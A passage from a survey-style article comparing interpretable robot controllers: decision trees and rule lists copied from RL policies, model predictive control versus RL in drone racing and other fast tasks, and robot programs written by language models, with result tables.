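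Shahnazari, Ayyoubzadeh and Keshtparvar (2025), in *BASIL*, reached a similar strategy by evolution. Their program generates 200 random lists of if-then rules, tries each for five episodes, and subtracts a penalty for every condition in the list. It keeps the best quarter, then mutates and recombines them, for up to 500 generations. The result for MountainCar has five rules:

1. If v > 0, push right.
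2. Otherwise, if x is between 0.3 and 0.6 and v > −0.07, push left.
3. Otherwise, if x > 0.3, push right.
4. Otherwise, if x < 0.6, push left.
5. Otherwise, if v > −0.03, push right. If no rule applies, push left.

Almost all of this is redundant. The episode ends when the car reaches x = 0.5, so x never gets to 0.6 and the fifth rule never applies. The third could apply only if the car were rolling left at top speed near the goal, but it has no room to reach that speed there. The other rules amount to "push right if moving right, otherwise push left".

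The list for Acrobot, a two-link pendulum that has to swing its tip above a given height, shrinks in the same way. Its first rule applies only if the fourth input is below −4, which never happens in the standard version of the task because that input is the sine of an angle and can't go below −1. The third rule gives the same action as the default. That leaves one rule, which is to turn one way if the second link's angular velocity is positive and the first link's is below 0.5, and the other way otherwise. Yet the paper describes the three rules as three distinct behaviors, the first of which is building up speed.

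These lists are readable enough that people can find such faults without running anything. But even a short policy can be published without anyone reading it carefully.

*BASIL* reports better scores than a DQN on Acrobot and MountainCar, though its figures come from single or typical runs and its DQNs were not especially strong. On Acrobot, its rules scored −75 and its DQN −94, while Vos and Verwer's DQN scored −66. On MountainCar, the rules scored −89 and the DQN −108. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, report −101 for their DQN. The rules still look better, but an average over a few episodes depends heavily on where the car starts. For CartPole, Shahnazari and colleagues found a single rule with two conditions that earned the maximum score of 500, so there is little doubt that a readable policy can solve that task.

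### Walking robots

A MuJoCo robot has to coordinate several joints at once, applying a continuously varying force to each. Even so, in 2018 Horia Mania, Aurelia Guy and Benjamin Recht solved MuJoCo tasks with linear policies, which they found by random search over the coefficients. A linear policy for HalfCheetah, which has 17 inputs and six driven joints, needs 102 coefficients plus any constants. A person could calculate a single action by hand, but would find it hard to tell from the coefficients how the robot runs.

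A policy can also "solve" a task while scoring far below the network it copies. The evaluation of 40,000 copies counted HalfCheetah as solved at 3,000 points, and it reports lowering some of the MuJoCo thresholds because they were too strict. Ringer and Tokic copied a HalfCheetah network that scores 8,898. Their tree, with up to 1,024 leaves, scored 5,023, which is well above the 3,000 threshold but only 56% of the network's score.

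Their results for other tasks show the same divide between simple control and walking:

| Task | Copied tree | Network |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 488 | 500 |
| MountainCar | −102 | −101 |
| Lunar lander | 233 | 149 |
| Swimmer (MuJoCo) | 355 | 355 |
| HalfCheetah (MuJoCo) | 5,023 | 8,898 |
| Walker2d (MuJoCo) | 1,815 | 3,917 |

The tree beat the network on the lunar lander, but the network scored below 200, the usual threshold for solving that task, which makes the win less impressive. On Walker2d, a two-legged walking robot, the tree's score varied by more than 1,000 points between episodes.

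A tree with a thousand leaves is too large to read usefully, so Ringer and Tokic also tried cutting their trees down. Their method counts how often the policy visits each part of the tree, removes the least-visited parts, and reruns the task to check that the score hasn't fallen too far. The rerun is needed because a rarely used branch may be essential, like one that prevents a fall. On the continuous-thrust version of the lunar lander, reducing the tree from 1,024 leaves to 32 lowered its score from 237 to 206, or from 90% to 78% of the network's score. Trees of around 120 leaves scored worse than the one with 32, which suggests that these measurements are quite noisy.

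Other kinds of tree may do better. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues use oblique trees, whose questions can compare two inputs, for example whether one joint's angle exceeds another's. They report that trees with at most 64 such questions match the network on HalfCheetah and Swimmer but fail to control Walker2d and the one-legged Hopper. These small trees did much better on HalfCheetah than Ringer and Tokic's large ones, and it's unclear why. The kind of question may be one reason, and the networks being copied may also have differed.

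*ORCAID* (Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues, 2026) combines oblique questions with a linear formula for each region of the state space. It merges neighboring regions when one formula works for both, and drops inputs that barely affect the result. On a version of MountainCar with continuous force, it produced two rules that performed as well as the network. Across nine control tasks, including HalfCheetah and Hopper, its rules generally kept more of the network's reward than plain trees did, which sometimes got less than 75% of it. Cubist, an older rule-learning method, did slightly better on HalfCheetah, but the difference was within the margin of error and Cubist's rules were longer.

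The rules also helped find mistakes in the network. Many of these tasks are symmetric, so a good policy should respond to leaning left and leaning right in mirror-image ways. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues mirrored some of the rules and let them override the network in the matching situations. This raised the network's return by up to 5% on the task of balancing a double pendulum.

### Games and the problem of pixels

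The Atari results depend heavily on the inputs. A network can learn Pong from the pixels on the screen, but a tree rule such as "pixel 3,412 is brighter than 0.6" is hard to interpret. The tree studies therefore use OCAtari, a tool that extracts the coordinates of the ball, the paddles and other objects from the game's memory.

Kohler and colleagues report that, with these inputs, oblique trees with 64 nodes matched or beat the networks on six of eight Atari games. They describe the scores on the other two as comparable, although they also say that no tree matched the network on Tennis. Trees that test one coordinate at a time could not come close to the networks at any size tested, because Pong depends on the ball's position relative to the paddle. For games with many objects, the researchers had to remove coordinates that never change before they could fit the trees, which reduced Seaquest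 from 172 inputs to 54.

When a policy is given the objects in a game, it doesn't have to find them in the image, so the comparison covers only the decisions that follow. A robot with a camera can't read the objects around it from game memory.

One way to handle Seaquest is to make only part of the policy readable. *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* (Emunds, Blüml and colleagues, 2026) presents NEXUS, a system in which a language model reads the game's manual and writes a short Python function that chooses between skills. For Seaquest, the function sends the submarine to the surface if oxygen is low or all the divers are on board. Otherwise, it has the submarine fight if an enemy is close or rescue a diver if one is available. Neural networks trained by RL carry out each skill. The function has four rules with four conditions, while an earlier system that used rules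 for every individual movement needed 16 rules with 46 conditions.

*NEXUS* scored higher than ordinary RL networks on Seaquest and rescued more divers, while the ordinary networks mostly shot enemies for points. When the researchers removed all the enemies, the readable function in *NEXUS* stopped selecting the fighting behavior, and performance improved. The ordinary networks still did poorly at rescuing divers. But Emunds and colleagues supplied the object positions, and people had to check and correct the language model's code. A reader can see why the submarine surfaces but not how it steers around a shark, so the result doesn't show that a fully readable policy can play Seaquest.

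*ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) keeps pixels as the input. A network compresses each image into 16 numbers, and a tree or formula uses them to choose the action. The paper reports competitive performance, with trees generally ahead of linear formulas. But nobody chose what the 16 numbers should represent, so a reader can check whether feature 7 is above 0.3 without knowing what that means. One of the networks copied in the study, for the maze game Ms. Pac-Man, took the same action throughout the recorded games. A tree with a single leaf would reproduce those actions perfectly, so agreement with a network doesn't necessarily show skill at the task.

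### Testing readability on people

*ReShap* is unusual in asking people to use the policies; most of the other studies judge readability by counting leaves, conditions or parameters. Participants saw a moment from a game and the readable policy, and had to work out which action the agent would take. They also watched clips and rated how much they trusted each agent. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues also had six language models rate the policies, and the models scored *ORCAID*'s rules above plain trees on most tasks but scored the trees slightly higher on two of the nine. The researchers leave it to future work to find out whether people would agree.

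Working out the next action tests simulatability for only one decision. Someone could work out every action correctly from the Acrobot rule list without noticing that its first rule can't apply.

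## How do model-based controllers fare against reinforcement learning in fast physical tasks?

Engineers were writing explainable controllers long before neural networks flew drones. They describe the machine's physics in equations, penalize unwanted behavior, and let an optimiser choose the commands. Unlike many of the decision trees, such a controller doesn't have to imitate a neural network. On racing drones, these controllers have lost to RL when their equations were slightly wrong, but have come close to it after engineers corrected the equations and tuned the penalties.

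### How model predictive control works

Model predictive control (MPC) plans a short way ahead, over and over. It needs a model that predicts the next state from the current state and command, x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k), a cost to minimise, and constraints such as a limit on thrust. The controller then repeats this loop:

1. Measure the current state.
2. Use the model to predict where different sequences of commands would take the machine over the next N steps, the horizon.
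3. Search for the sequence that costs least and breaks no constraint.
4. Carry out only the first command, then start again from the new state.

Suppose a drone hovers 4 m from a target. Each second it can change its speed by +1, 0 or −1 m/s, and it then flies at the new speed for that second. The cost adds up the squared distance to the target after each of the next three seconds. Three of the 27 possible plans are:

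| Speed changes | Distance travelled | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| +1, +1, +1 | 1, 3, 6 m | 9 + 1 + 4 = 14 |
| +1, +1, −1 | 1, 3, 4 m | 9 + 1 + 0 = **10** |
| +1, 0, 0 | 1, 2, 3 m | 9 + 4 + 1 = 14 |

The middle plan has the lowest penalty of all 27, so the drone speeds up by 1 m/s. Under that plan, the drone would still be moving when it reached the target, but this adds no penalty because the horizon ends there. A second later, the horizon extends one step further, and the best plan becomes +1, −1, −1, which stops the drone exactly on the target.

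A person can inspect the controller's model, cost function, constraints and plan. If an engineer adds a speed limit of 1 m/s, the controller switches to the last plan in the table, and it's obvious why. But nobody could work through the optimisation by hand in reasonable time, because a real drone's state has 13 numbers and the controller sets four inputs. In Lipton's terms, MPC is decomposable but not simulatable. The plan is still a faithful explanation of the drone's current command, because that command is the plan's first step. It doesn't explain later commands, since the next plan may be different.

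### Three controllers on one drone

Drone racing is a hard test for MPC because the drone has to fly through a sequence of gates as fast as possible, and a small error can cause a crash. *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing* (Song, Romero and colleagues, 2023) compared an RL policy with two forms of MPC on the same drone and track.

One method, trajectory tracking, starts with hours of computation to find the fastest possible lap. During the flight, MPC steers the drone towards where the plan says it should be at each moment. The other method, contouring control, also follows a path but sets the timing during the flight, balancing fast progress along the path against staying close to it. *Model Predictive Contouring Control for Time-Optimal Quadrotor Flight* (2021) adapted this method to drone racing, so that one optimisation handles both the timing and the steering.

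The RL policy has no planned path. At each step, its reward is the distance the drone has gained towards the next gate, minus a small penalty for rotating quickly. If the drone gets 0.2 m closer while rotating at 3 radians per second, the reward is 0.2 − 0.01 × 3 = 0.17. A collision subtracts 10, and finishing the race adds 10.

The researchers based all three controllers on the same simple physics model. They tested each controller in a simulator that used this model, in a more realistic simulator with detailed aerodynamics, and on the real drone. Each simulated test used 50 random starting positions. The table gives average lap times and success rates.

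| Test | Trajectory tracking | Contouring control | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple simulator | 4.92 s, 44% | 5.03 s, 76% | 5.14 s, 100% |
| Realistic simulator | no finish, 0% | 5.34 s, 20% | 5.26 s, 100% |
| Real drone | no finish, 0% | 5.54 s, 50% | 5.35 s, 85% |

Both forms of MPC were faster than RL in the simple simulator, but they crashed more often. Even these simulations included a 40-millisecond delay and random changes in thrust and drag. A lap planned to be as fast as possible uses all the available thrust, leaving the drone none to correct errors.

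Model predictive control (MPC) can be reliable if it flies more slowly. In earlier work, other engineers limited the thrust that trajectory tracking could use, and the real drone finished every time. Its lap time was 6.12 seconds, about 14% longer than the RL policy's. A contouring controller that an expert had tuned at the track averaged 5.8 seconds, about 8% longer than the RL policy. The RL policy failed in 15% of its real flights, so the thrust-limited controller might be the better choice for a delivery drone.

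### A better objective

Song and colleagues then asked whether RL had performed better because it optimises better or because its objective was better. They trained an RL policy to follow the fastest planned lap, using exactly the same objective as MPC. MPC followed the plan more closely in both simulators. Both controllers finished in about 4.9 seconds in the simple simulator, and both failed in the realistic one.

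Next, they used the same RL algorithm with the reward for progress towards the gates. They also left out domain randomisation, which varies the simulated physics during training so that the policy learns to cope with errors in the model. The policy still passed every gate in both simulators.

| | Follow the planned lap | Make progress through the gates |
|---|---|---|
| **MPC** | Fails in the realistic simulator | Not tested |
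| **RL** | Fails in the realistic simulator | Succeeds in both simulators |

Song and colleagues conclude that RL won because it optimised the task more directly. The model-based controller follows a plan that sets the drone's position at each moment. If the drone is a tenth of a second late at 20 m/s, the planned position is already 2 m ahead, and the controller may cut a corner to catch up. The RL policy has no such schedule. It also learned that positions near the edge of a gate are risky, while the tracking objective depends only on the drone's distance from the plan.

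The experiment shows convincingly that the objective matters for RL. It can't show how MPC would perform with the same objective, because classic optimal control methods can't optimise the gate reward. That reward is also only a proxy for a fast lap, though a closer one than following a timed trajectory.

The planned path is also one of the main reasons people can understand this kind of controller. Song and colleagues note that engineers like to separate planning from control partly because they can interpret the output of each. Here the separation also restricted how the drone could fly, an example of the expression gap.

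### Improving the model and the cost

Control engineers can object that the MPC in this comparison had a crude model and a poorly chosen cost function. *MPCC++* (Krinner, Romero and colleagues, 2024) improved both. The work comes partly from the Zurich group behind the earlier comparison, and Angel Romero worked on both papers, so the researchers are specialists who know the competing RL methods well.

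Krinner and colleagues made three changes to contouring control. First, they required the planned flight to stay inside a tunnel that is wide between the gates and narrow at each one. The older version had no firm rule against hitting a gate. It increased the penalty for leaving the path near each gate, using separate settings for every gate, and always traded safety against speed. Second, they added a correction to the physics model, learned from real flights, for forces such as air resistance. Third, they used an automatic search to tune the controller's settings to reduce the lap time.

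They report lap times similar to those of the best RL policy, no gate crashes in simulation or real flights, and speeds above 80 km/h. This is the best evidence that a model-based controller can match RL in drone racing. It also fits Song and colleagues' explanation, because tuning by lap time brings the controller's cost function closer to the real task. But the improved controller relies on learning from data for both its physics model and its settings. People can still inspect the tunnel and the plan, although the numbers in the cost function now come from a search rather than an engineer's reasoning.

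Poor tuning has affected other comparisons too. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Kunapuli, Welde and colleagues, 2025) studied geometric control, a simpler method that does no planning and uses formulas an engineer can work out on paper. The controller calculates the acceleration the drone needs by multiplying its position and velocity errors by fixed numbers called gains, then adding terms for gravity and the target's acceleration. With gains of 4 and 3, a drone that is 0.5 m too far right and drifting right at 0.2 m/s should accelerate left at 4 × 0.5 + 3 × 0.2 = 2.6 m/s². The controller uses a second formula to turn the drone in the right direction, and has eight gains to tune in total.

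Earlier studies often reported that RL beats this formula. Kunapuli and colleagues found that many of these studies had trained the RL policy on the test task, while an engineer had tuned the formula by hand for hovering. Some had also removed the part of the formula that uses the target's future movement. When both controllers were optimized for the same objective on the same task, with the same information, they followed a moving target about equally well in simulation. On an ordinary drone, RL scored 14.2 out of 15 and the formula 13.4, while on a drone with a fixed arm, RL scored 13.6 and the formula 13.8. The paper concludes that the formula scores higher, but it did so only on the drone with the arm, and both differences are small compared with the variation between trials.

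RL had a clear advantage when the drone had to move suddenly. In a test of catching a thrown ball, the success rates were:

| Time to reach the ball | RL | RL with the formula's inputs | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.79 s | 65% | 72% | 30% |
| 1.09 s | 100% | 75% | 37% |
| 1.53 s | 100% | 85% | 49% |
| 1.99 s | 99% | 94% | 97% |

The formula's input includes the drone's centre of mass but not the end of its arm. An RL policy with the same restriction caught far more of the fast balls, so missing information doesn't explain most of the difference. Kunapuli and colleagues suspect that the cause is the formula's fixed structure, which first works out an acceleration and then turns the drone to produce it. MPC doesn't have this structure, so the result is weak evidence of how well MPC would catch.

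RL also depends on a physics model, namely the simulator in which it trains. Kunapuli and colleagues trained one policy in a simulator without realistic motors and then tested it with them. It scored 2.9, while a policy trained with realistic motors scored 13.1. The formula scored about 12.7 whichever simulator the engineers used to tune it. This failure isn't inevitable, since Song and colleagues' policy coped with a jump from simple to realistic physics. An error in the equations can hurt either approach, but it may be harder to trace once it has shaped thousands of network weights.

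### Races against human champions

In 2022, Swift, a drone with an RL policy, became the first to beat champion pilots in head-to-head races (results published in 2023). Song and colleagues' policy also set faster laps than three professional pilots that June. It had trained for only ten minutes in simulation, but it had the major advantage of cameras around the arena that measured its position almost perfectly.

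A later drone won without such help, using one camera and a motion sensor. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which won a knockout tournament against three world champions in Abu Dhabi in April 2025. Its best time for two laps was 16.56 seconds, while the champions' best time in the official knockout results was 19.71. Those results list no finishing time for any champion in the races against the drone, and none for the drone in the final. The drone was clearly faster, but the tournament tested avoiding crashes as much as speed.

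The MonoRace policy runs 500 times a second and has only three layers of 64 neurons, but the connections between those layers involve more than 8,000 weights, far too many for a person to follow. Other parts of the system are easier to check. Guido de Croon, one of its designers, told Live Science that the control network receives an estimate of the drone's state, not the camera image (*World's fastest AI-powered racing drone outflies the best human pilots*). An engineer can therefore compare the estimated position with the real one to tell whether an error came from the estimate or from the control network.

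In the most recent contest, held in January 2026, the human world champion MinChan Kim beat a drone from the team TII Racing by five races to four, according to ITWeb's *A2RL Drone Championship Sets the Pace for AI in Autonomous Flight* (2026), a press release from the organisers. The drone hit a gate in the deciding race and could not recover. TII Racing had set the event's fastest autonomous lap, at 12.03 seconds, ahead of the MonoRace team's 12.83. The organisers did not say whether TII's controller used RL, MPC or both, so the defeat isn't evidence against either.

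Cars show a similar pattern. *Race to Recovery* (2026) describes RL as the strongest demonstrated approach to driving at the limit of a car's grip, and cites a policy that was the first to set superhuman lap times in the simulator Gran Turismo. According to the paper, that policy used essentially the objective of contouring control as its reward, but had no separate planner. Model-based controllers have made full-size cars drift on real roads or tracks, where the physics is less predictable than in a game.

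### Legs and fingers

Walking is harder to model than flying because the physics changes abruptly whenever a foot touches the ground. A common form of MPC treats the robot as a single solid body and calculates how hard each foot should push. The MIT Cheetah 3, a four-legged robot, used this method in 2018. The controller usually follows a fixed schedule for which feet are on the ground, so its prediction is wrong when a foot lands early on an unseen step.

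*CTBC* (2025), which uses RL to train a wheeled two-legged robot to climb, argues that this need for accurate models limits MPC. It traces the rise of RL in walking to a 2019 study in which a policy received a desired speed and set the joint positions. A later policy enabled the two-legged robot Cassie to climb stairs without seeing them. But Cassie on stairs and Cheetah 3 under MPC are different robots doing different tasks, so these results don't measure how much better RL is.

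Contact-implicit MPC is a model-based method that chooses when each foot should touch the ground as part of the optimisation, instead of following a fixed schedule. This makes the plan more flexible but the search harder.

The search is harder still for a robot hand that turns an object in its fingers. If the hand can touch the object in ten places, and each contact can stick, slide or separate, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations at every moment. RL avoids listing them by trying many random movements and learning which ones work on average. A planner can get a similar effect by smoothing its contact equations, so that force builds up gradually as a finger approaches and small changes in a movement have small effects. This smoothing makes the model less accurate at the moment of contact.

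In 2019, OpenAI demonstrated a robot hand that turned the faces of a Rubik's cube using a policy trained by RL in simulation. An ordinary solving algorithm chose the sequence of turns, so a person could check the solution but not the finger movements. The demonstration showed that RL can handle the many contacts between the fingers and the cube, but it did not compare RL with MPC on the same hand, so it doesn't establish that a model-based controller would have failed. In slower manipulation, such as assembly and folding, the main alternative to RL is imitation learning.

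### Table tennis

A table tennis robot has well under a second to respond. *Hardware Design for Table Tennis Robot Capable of Beating Professional Players* (Mukai, Adodin and colleagues, 2026) describes Ace, a robot with eight joints and an RL policy that has beaten several professionals. Ace can repeat a full swing every 0.8 seconds and move the center of its racket at up to 22 m/s, so its success is partly due to its hardware. The engineers also measured how each joint responds, including its delay, and put those models into the simulator. Training the policy therefore depended on explicit models of the robot's physics.

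In *HITTER* (2025), a model-based planner predicts the ball's flight, and an RL policy moves a humanoid robot's body to hit it. The robot sustained rallies of up to 106 shots with people. An earlier Google DeepMind robot used a high-level controller to choose between separate stroke policies. It reached human-level play, according to *Diff-Muscle* (2026), though on a simpler robot arm.

These results don't rank the methods, because beating a professional is harder than keeping up a long rally and the robots have different bodies. They do suggest that explicit models are most useful for predicting the ball's path. A ball in flight follows fairly simple equations, so an engineer can check whether *HITTER* predicted its path correctly. The movement of a whole humanoid body is much harder to plan by hand, and *HITTER* uses RL for that.

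### Combinations and guarantees

Many engineers now combine model-based control with reinforcement learning. *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) surveys ways to do this, and *Residual MPC* (2025) and *RL-Augmented MPC for Non-Gaited Legged and Hybrid Locomotion* (2026) apply such combinations to robots.

When a model-based controller includes a learned part, how much a person can understand depends on where that part goes. *Actor-Critic Model Predictive Control* (2023) puts MPC inside a policy trained by RL. The controller keeps replanning with known physics, while its objective adapts to the reward. An engineer can still inspect the planned flight, but the objective used to choose it is now learned. In a residual design, a network adds a correction to a conventional controller's command. If the correction can change each motor's force by at most 10%,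 the original plan is still a good guide to what the robot will do. Without a limit, the plan may explain very little of the robot's behavior.

Engineers can also use a model to prove that the controller will stay within its constraints. Krinner and colleagues require each plan to end on a known lap that stays inside the tunnel and can repeat forever. If the controller has a safe plan now, it will also have one at the next step, because it can drop the command the drone has just carried out and add one more step of the known lap to the end. This property is called recursive feasibility. Krinner and colleagues point out that RL policies lack such theoretical guarantees.

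The proof applies only if the drone moves almost exactly as the model predicts. A gust of wind or a failing battery can make the prediction wrong, and the 0% success rate of trajectory tracking on the real drone shows how badly an optimal plan can then fail. When a design combines RL and MPC, their order also matters. If RL only supplies an objective and MPC computes the final command, the proof can still apply. If a network changes the command afterwards, it can push the drone out of the tunnel, so engineers need a new proof that covers the network too.

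## Can programs written by a language model control a robot as well as a trained policy?

Building a model-based controller takes a lot of an engineer's time and expertise. A language model can write a robot program in seconds from a plain-language instruction, and a person can read the program before the robot moves. On simulated tasks with household objects, the best of these programs do about as well as trained vision-language-action models (VLAs) under familiar conditions, and much better when someone moves the objects or changes the instruction. On harder assembly tasks with a real robot, an agent that kept rewriting its program did far better than programs fixed beforehand, but nobody can read such an agent's whole policy in advance.

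### From an instruction to a movement

Researchers call this approach code as policy, after a 2022 paper by Liang and colleagues. The language model receives the instruction and a description of the functions it may call. These ready-made functions, such as "find this object" or "move the gripper here", are known as primitives. The model combines them in an ordinary program, usually in Python. For the instruction "put the soup can in the basket", it might write something like this invented example:

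```python
for attempt in range(3):
    can = locate("soup can")
    move_gripper(can.x, can.y, can.z + 0.15)
    move_gripper(can.x, can.y, can.z)
    close_gripper()
    move_gripper(can.x, can.y, can.z + 0.25)
    if gripper_width() > 0.03:
        break

basket = locate("basket")
move_gripper(basket.x, basket.y, basket.z + 0.30)
open_gripper()
```

The robot finds the can, lowers the gripper onto it from 15 cm above, closes the fingers and lifts. A soup can is about 7 cm wide, so if the fingers are still more than 3 cm apart after the lift, they are probably holding it. Otherwise the robot looks for the can again and retries, up to three attempts in all.

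A careful reader will notice that if all three attempts fail, the robot still carries its empty gripper to the basket, opens it and stops. An engineer could fix this mistake with an extra line or two. The engineer could probably find the same flaw in a VLA only by running it until it failed.

Each primitive runs several steps that the program doesn't show. When the program calls `locate`, a neural network marks the pixels that match the words "soup can", a depth camera measures the distance at those pixels, and a geometric calculation converts the result into a position. When it calls `move_gripper`, a solver calculates joint angles that would put the gripper in the right place, a planner looks for a path without collisions, and a controller drives the motors.

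| Part | What a reader can check | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Order of steps, loop, 3 cm test | Everything | Nothing |
| `locate("soup can")` | The words passed in and the position returned | Why the network chose those pixels |
| `move_gripper(...)` | The target position and the solver's equations | The exact path, until the solver computes it |
| The language model | The program it wrote | Why it wrote that program |

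The last row matters less once the program is final, because the language model then plays no further part and the program is the policy. The perception network still runs, though, and if it mistakes a tin of paint for the soup can, the gripper will go to the paint even if the code looks sensible.

### How much work do the ready-made functions do?

Early systems offered primitives such as `stack_objs_in_order()`, which does most of a stacking task by itself. Success with such a function is weak evidence that the language model can control a robot. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CaP-X*, therefore tested 12 language models with different amounts of help. They used seven simulated tasks, from lifting a cube to passing an object between two arms, and ran 100 trials of each task at each of these levels:

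1. High-level functions written by people, with exact object positions from the simulator.
2. The same functions, with positions estimated from camera images.
3. Low-level functions, such as a solver for joint angles, with examples of how to use them.
4. Low-level functions with only a description of each.

Average success fell as the researchers gave the models less help. Programs crashed more often at the lower levels, but the crashes explain only part of the decline. At the lowest level, programs that human experts wrote with the same functions succeeded in 88.5% of trials on average, and no model matched that rate.

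The experts were seven of the paper's authors, each with at least two years of experience programming robots. They could run their programs and fix errors before the test, while the models had to write each program without a trial run. Some of the gap therefore comes from the experts' chance to test and revise their programs, rather than from greater skill.

Most models improved when Fu and colleagues let them see error messages and printed output and then write new code. Adding raw camera images gave worse results than text alone. Having a separate vision-language model describe what had changed in the scene helped more. Their agent, CaP-Agent0, combines these descriptions with a library of nine helper functions drawn from earlier successful programs, and merges several draft programs at each turn. Using only low-level functions, it matched or beat the experts' programs on four of the seven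 tasks.

Newer models need less help to control a robot. *CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) also removes the depth camera and the perception networks, so the agent has to pick out points in ordinary camera images itself. On 25 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 73.3% of attempts and solved 22 tasks at least once in three attempts. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 49.3% with the better of two sets of supporting software, and the weakest of the nine agents reached 2.7%. Each task always began from the same scene, so these scores don't measure how well the agents cope with new layouts.

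Removing the perception functions also makes the programs harder to check. Instead of `locate("soup can")`, the code may contain a pair of pixel coordinates that the language model chose from the image. A reader can mark that point on the image and see whether it lies on the can, but the opaque step of finding the can now happens inside the language model.

### When the task changes

VLAs learn mainly from human demonstrations, so they may perform well only in situations that resemble those demonstrations. LIBERO is a widely used set of simulated tasks on which VLAs often succeed more than 90% of the time. A harder version, LIBERO-PRO, makes small changes. It may swap the positions of two objects, or change the instruction from "put the moka pot on the stove" to "put the frypan on the stove". Fu and colleagues compared CaP-Agent0 with three VLAs on 30 of these tasks, in groups that emphasize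 different objects, goals and spatial arrangements:

| Policy | Objects: moved / new instruction | Goals: moved / new instruction | Spatial: moved / new instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| π0 | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| π0.5 | 17% / 1% | 38% / 0% | 20% / 1% |
| CaP-Agent0 | 22% / 18% | 26% / 17% | 12% / 14% |

When the instruction changed, the VLAs almost never succeeded, while the programs succeeded about one time in six. When the objects moved, π0.5 did better than the programs in two of the three groups. All the scores are too low for practical use. The table includes no network trained with RL to move the arm, so it compares the programs only with imitation learning.

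A small change in the wording of an instruction can make a VLA fail more often. *VLCP* (Naouali, Wu and colleagues, 2026) changed "pick up the butter and place it in the basket" to "put the butter in the basket", and made the same change for five other objects. The success rate of VLA-0, a VLA trained on LIBERO, fell from 97.3% to 75.0% overall and from 96% to zero for the butter. The paper's code-writing system was less sensitive to the wording, but it succeeded only 40% of the time with either version, far less often than VLA-0 overall. The reworded tests had only ten attempts per object, so the results for single objects are rough.

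### Rehearsing a program before using it

The low scores for programs are out of date. *ASPIRE* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) averaged 99% on 80 LIBERO-PRO tasks using Claude Opus 5.5. The system writes one program for each task, debugs it on a few practice layouts, and then tests it unchanged on 50 new layouts.

The debugging relies on a record of each function call, with its inputs, its outputs, and images from before and after. In one household task, a robot kept finding a radio on a table but never reached it. The record showed that `locate` had worked and that the navigation function had returned a planning error every time. The target position was within about 20 cm of the table's edge, inside the planner's safety margin, so the robot couldn't stand there. The agent added code to approach the radio from other directions and saved the repair as a written note for later tasks. If repeated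 repairs to a program fail, the system tries several different programs and continues from the best ones.

Rehearsal greatly improves the success rate. With the older Claude Opus 4.6, the basic system succeeded 14% of the time on three groups of LIBERO-PRO tasks. Adding the detailed records raised this to 62%, and searching among different programs raised it to 72%. The final programs stayed fixed during testing, so the improvement came from the rehearsal beforehand.

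Some of the programs use strategies a person might not expect. One task is to put an upright book under a shelf that is too low for a hand holding the book. The human demonstrator tilted the book and slid it in. The program written by Claude Opus 5.5 knocks the book flat and pushes it under, which worked in 68% of layouts. A reader can see this strategy in the code and object to it if the book is valuable.

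The 99% result isn't a fair win over VLAs, because the system practised on layouts of the changed tasks, while the VLAs had learned only from the original tasks. The test doesn't show how well a VLA would do with the same practice.

In *GaP*, a more structured approach by Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026), the language model arranges functions in a graph. Each node does a single job, such as taking a picture or planning a grasp, and the connections show where each node's output goes. Software can check before the robot moves that every node receives the kind of input it expects. This check was important for the small language model that Chen and colleagues used. When it wrote ordinary Python instead, it got function names and input formats wrong and never succeeded.

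They compared the graphs with two VLAs on simulated grocery tasks, with 100 trials for each figure:

| Test | π0.5 | MolmoAct2 | GaP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original LIBERO positions | 96% | 97% | 95% |
| Positions swapped, as in LIBERO-PRO | 24% | 43% | 95% |
| Objects moved within a 20 × 20 cm area | 78% | 90% | 95% |
| All of the new position changes combined | 20% | 20% | 97% |
| Packing six items, varied positions | 18% | 18% | 98% |

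All three do equally well when the objects are where they were during the VLAs' training. The graphs have an advantage because they calculate movements from the object's measured position. But *GaP* assumes a known workspace and robot, 3D models of the objects, and a known range of starting positions. These assumptions are reasonable in a factory that packs the same products every day, but much less so in an unfamiliar kitchen.

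Chen and colleagues also compared a graph generated by the language model with one that an expert had built by hand. In a simulated task where two arms lift and flip a crate, the generated graph succeeded in 143 of 150 trials and the expert's in 148, at almost the same speed.

### Training the programmer with reinforcement learning

Debugging improves one program at a time, but reinforcement learning can improve the language model that writes the programs. Fu and colleagues showed this with Qwen 2.5 Coder, a small model with 7 billion parameters. The model wrote several programs for the same task, the simulator ran them, and training made the model more likely to write programs like those that beat the group's average. They trained it for 50 rounds on each of three tasks. The programs received exact object positions during training but relied on cameras in the tests.

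| Author of the program | Lift cube, simulation | Stack cubes, simulation | Wipe spill, simulation | Lift cube, real robot | Stack cubes, real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen before RL | 25% | 4% | 30% | 24% | 12% |
| Qwen after RL | 80% | 44% | 93% | 84% | 76% |
| Human experts | 93% | 73% | 100% | 92% | 84% |

Each real-robot figure comes from 25 trials, so the trained model lifted the cube 21 times and the experts' program 23 times. Skills learned in simulation probably carried over well because the model learned how to combine functions. These functions handle the differences between simulated and real cameras and motors.

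RL can therefore also produce a readable policy by training a language model to write it. The training changes billions of numbers in the model that nobody can interpret, but the resulting policy is a short program that people can read. Copying an RL-trained network into a decision tree also produces a readable policy, but here the network writes the policy itself. The experiment doesn't show how much performance, if any, is lost by using a readable program, because Fu and colleagues didn't compare these programs with a network that RL had trained to move the arm directly.

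### An agent that rewrites its program as it works

In *Agent as Policy for Robotic Manipulation* (Jia, Lin and colleagues, 2026), the language model stays in control throughout the task. The agent requests camera images, writes a small program, runs it on the robot, checks the result and writes the next one. The model is not trained for the task, and its weights stay fixed. It receives documentation for the robot, along with an instruction in words, a picture of the goal or a video of a person doing the task. An overhead camera shows the scene, and a wrist camera also measures depth.

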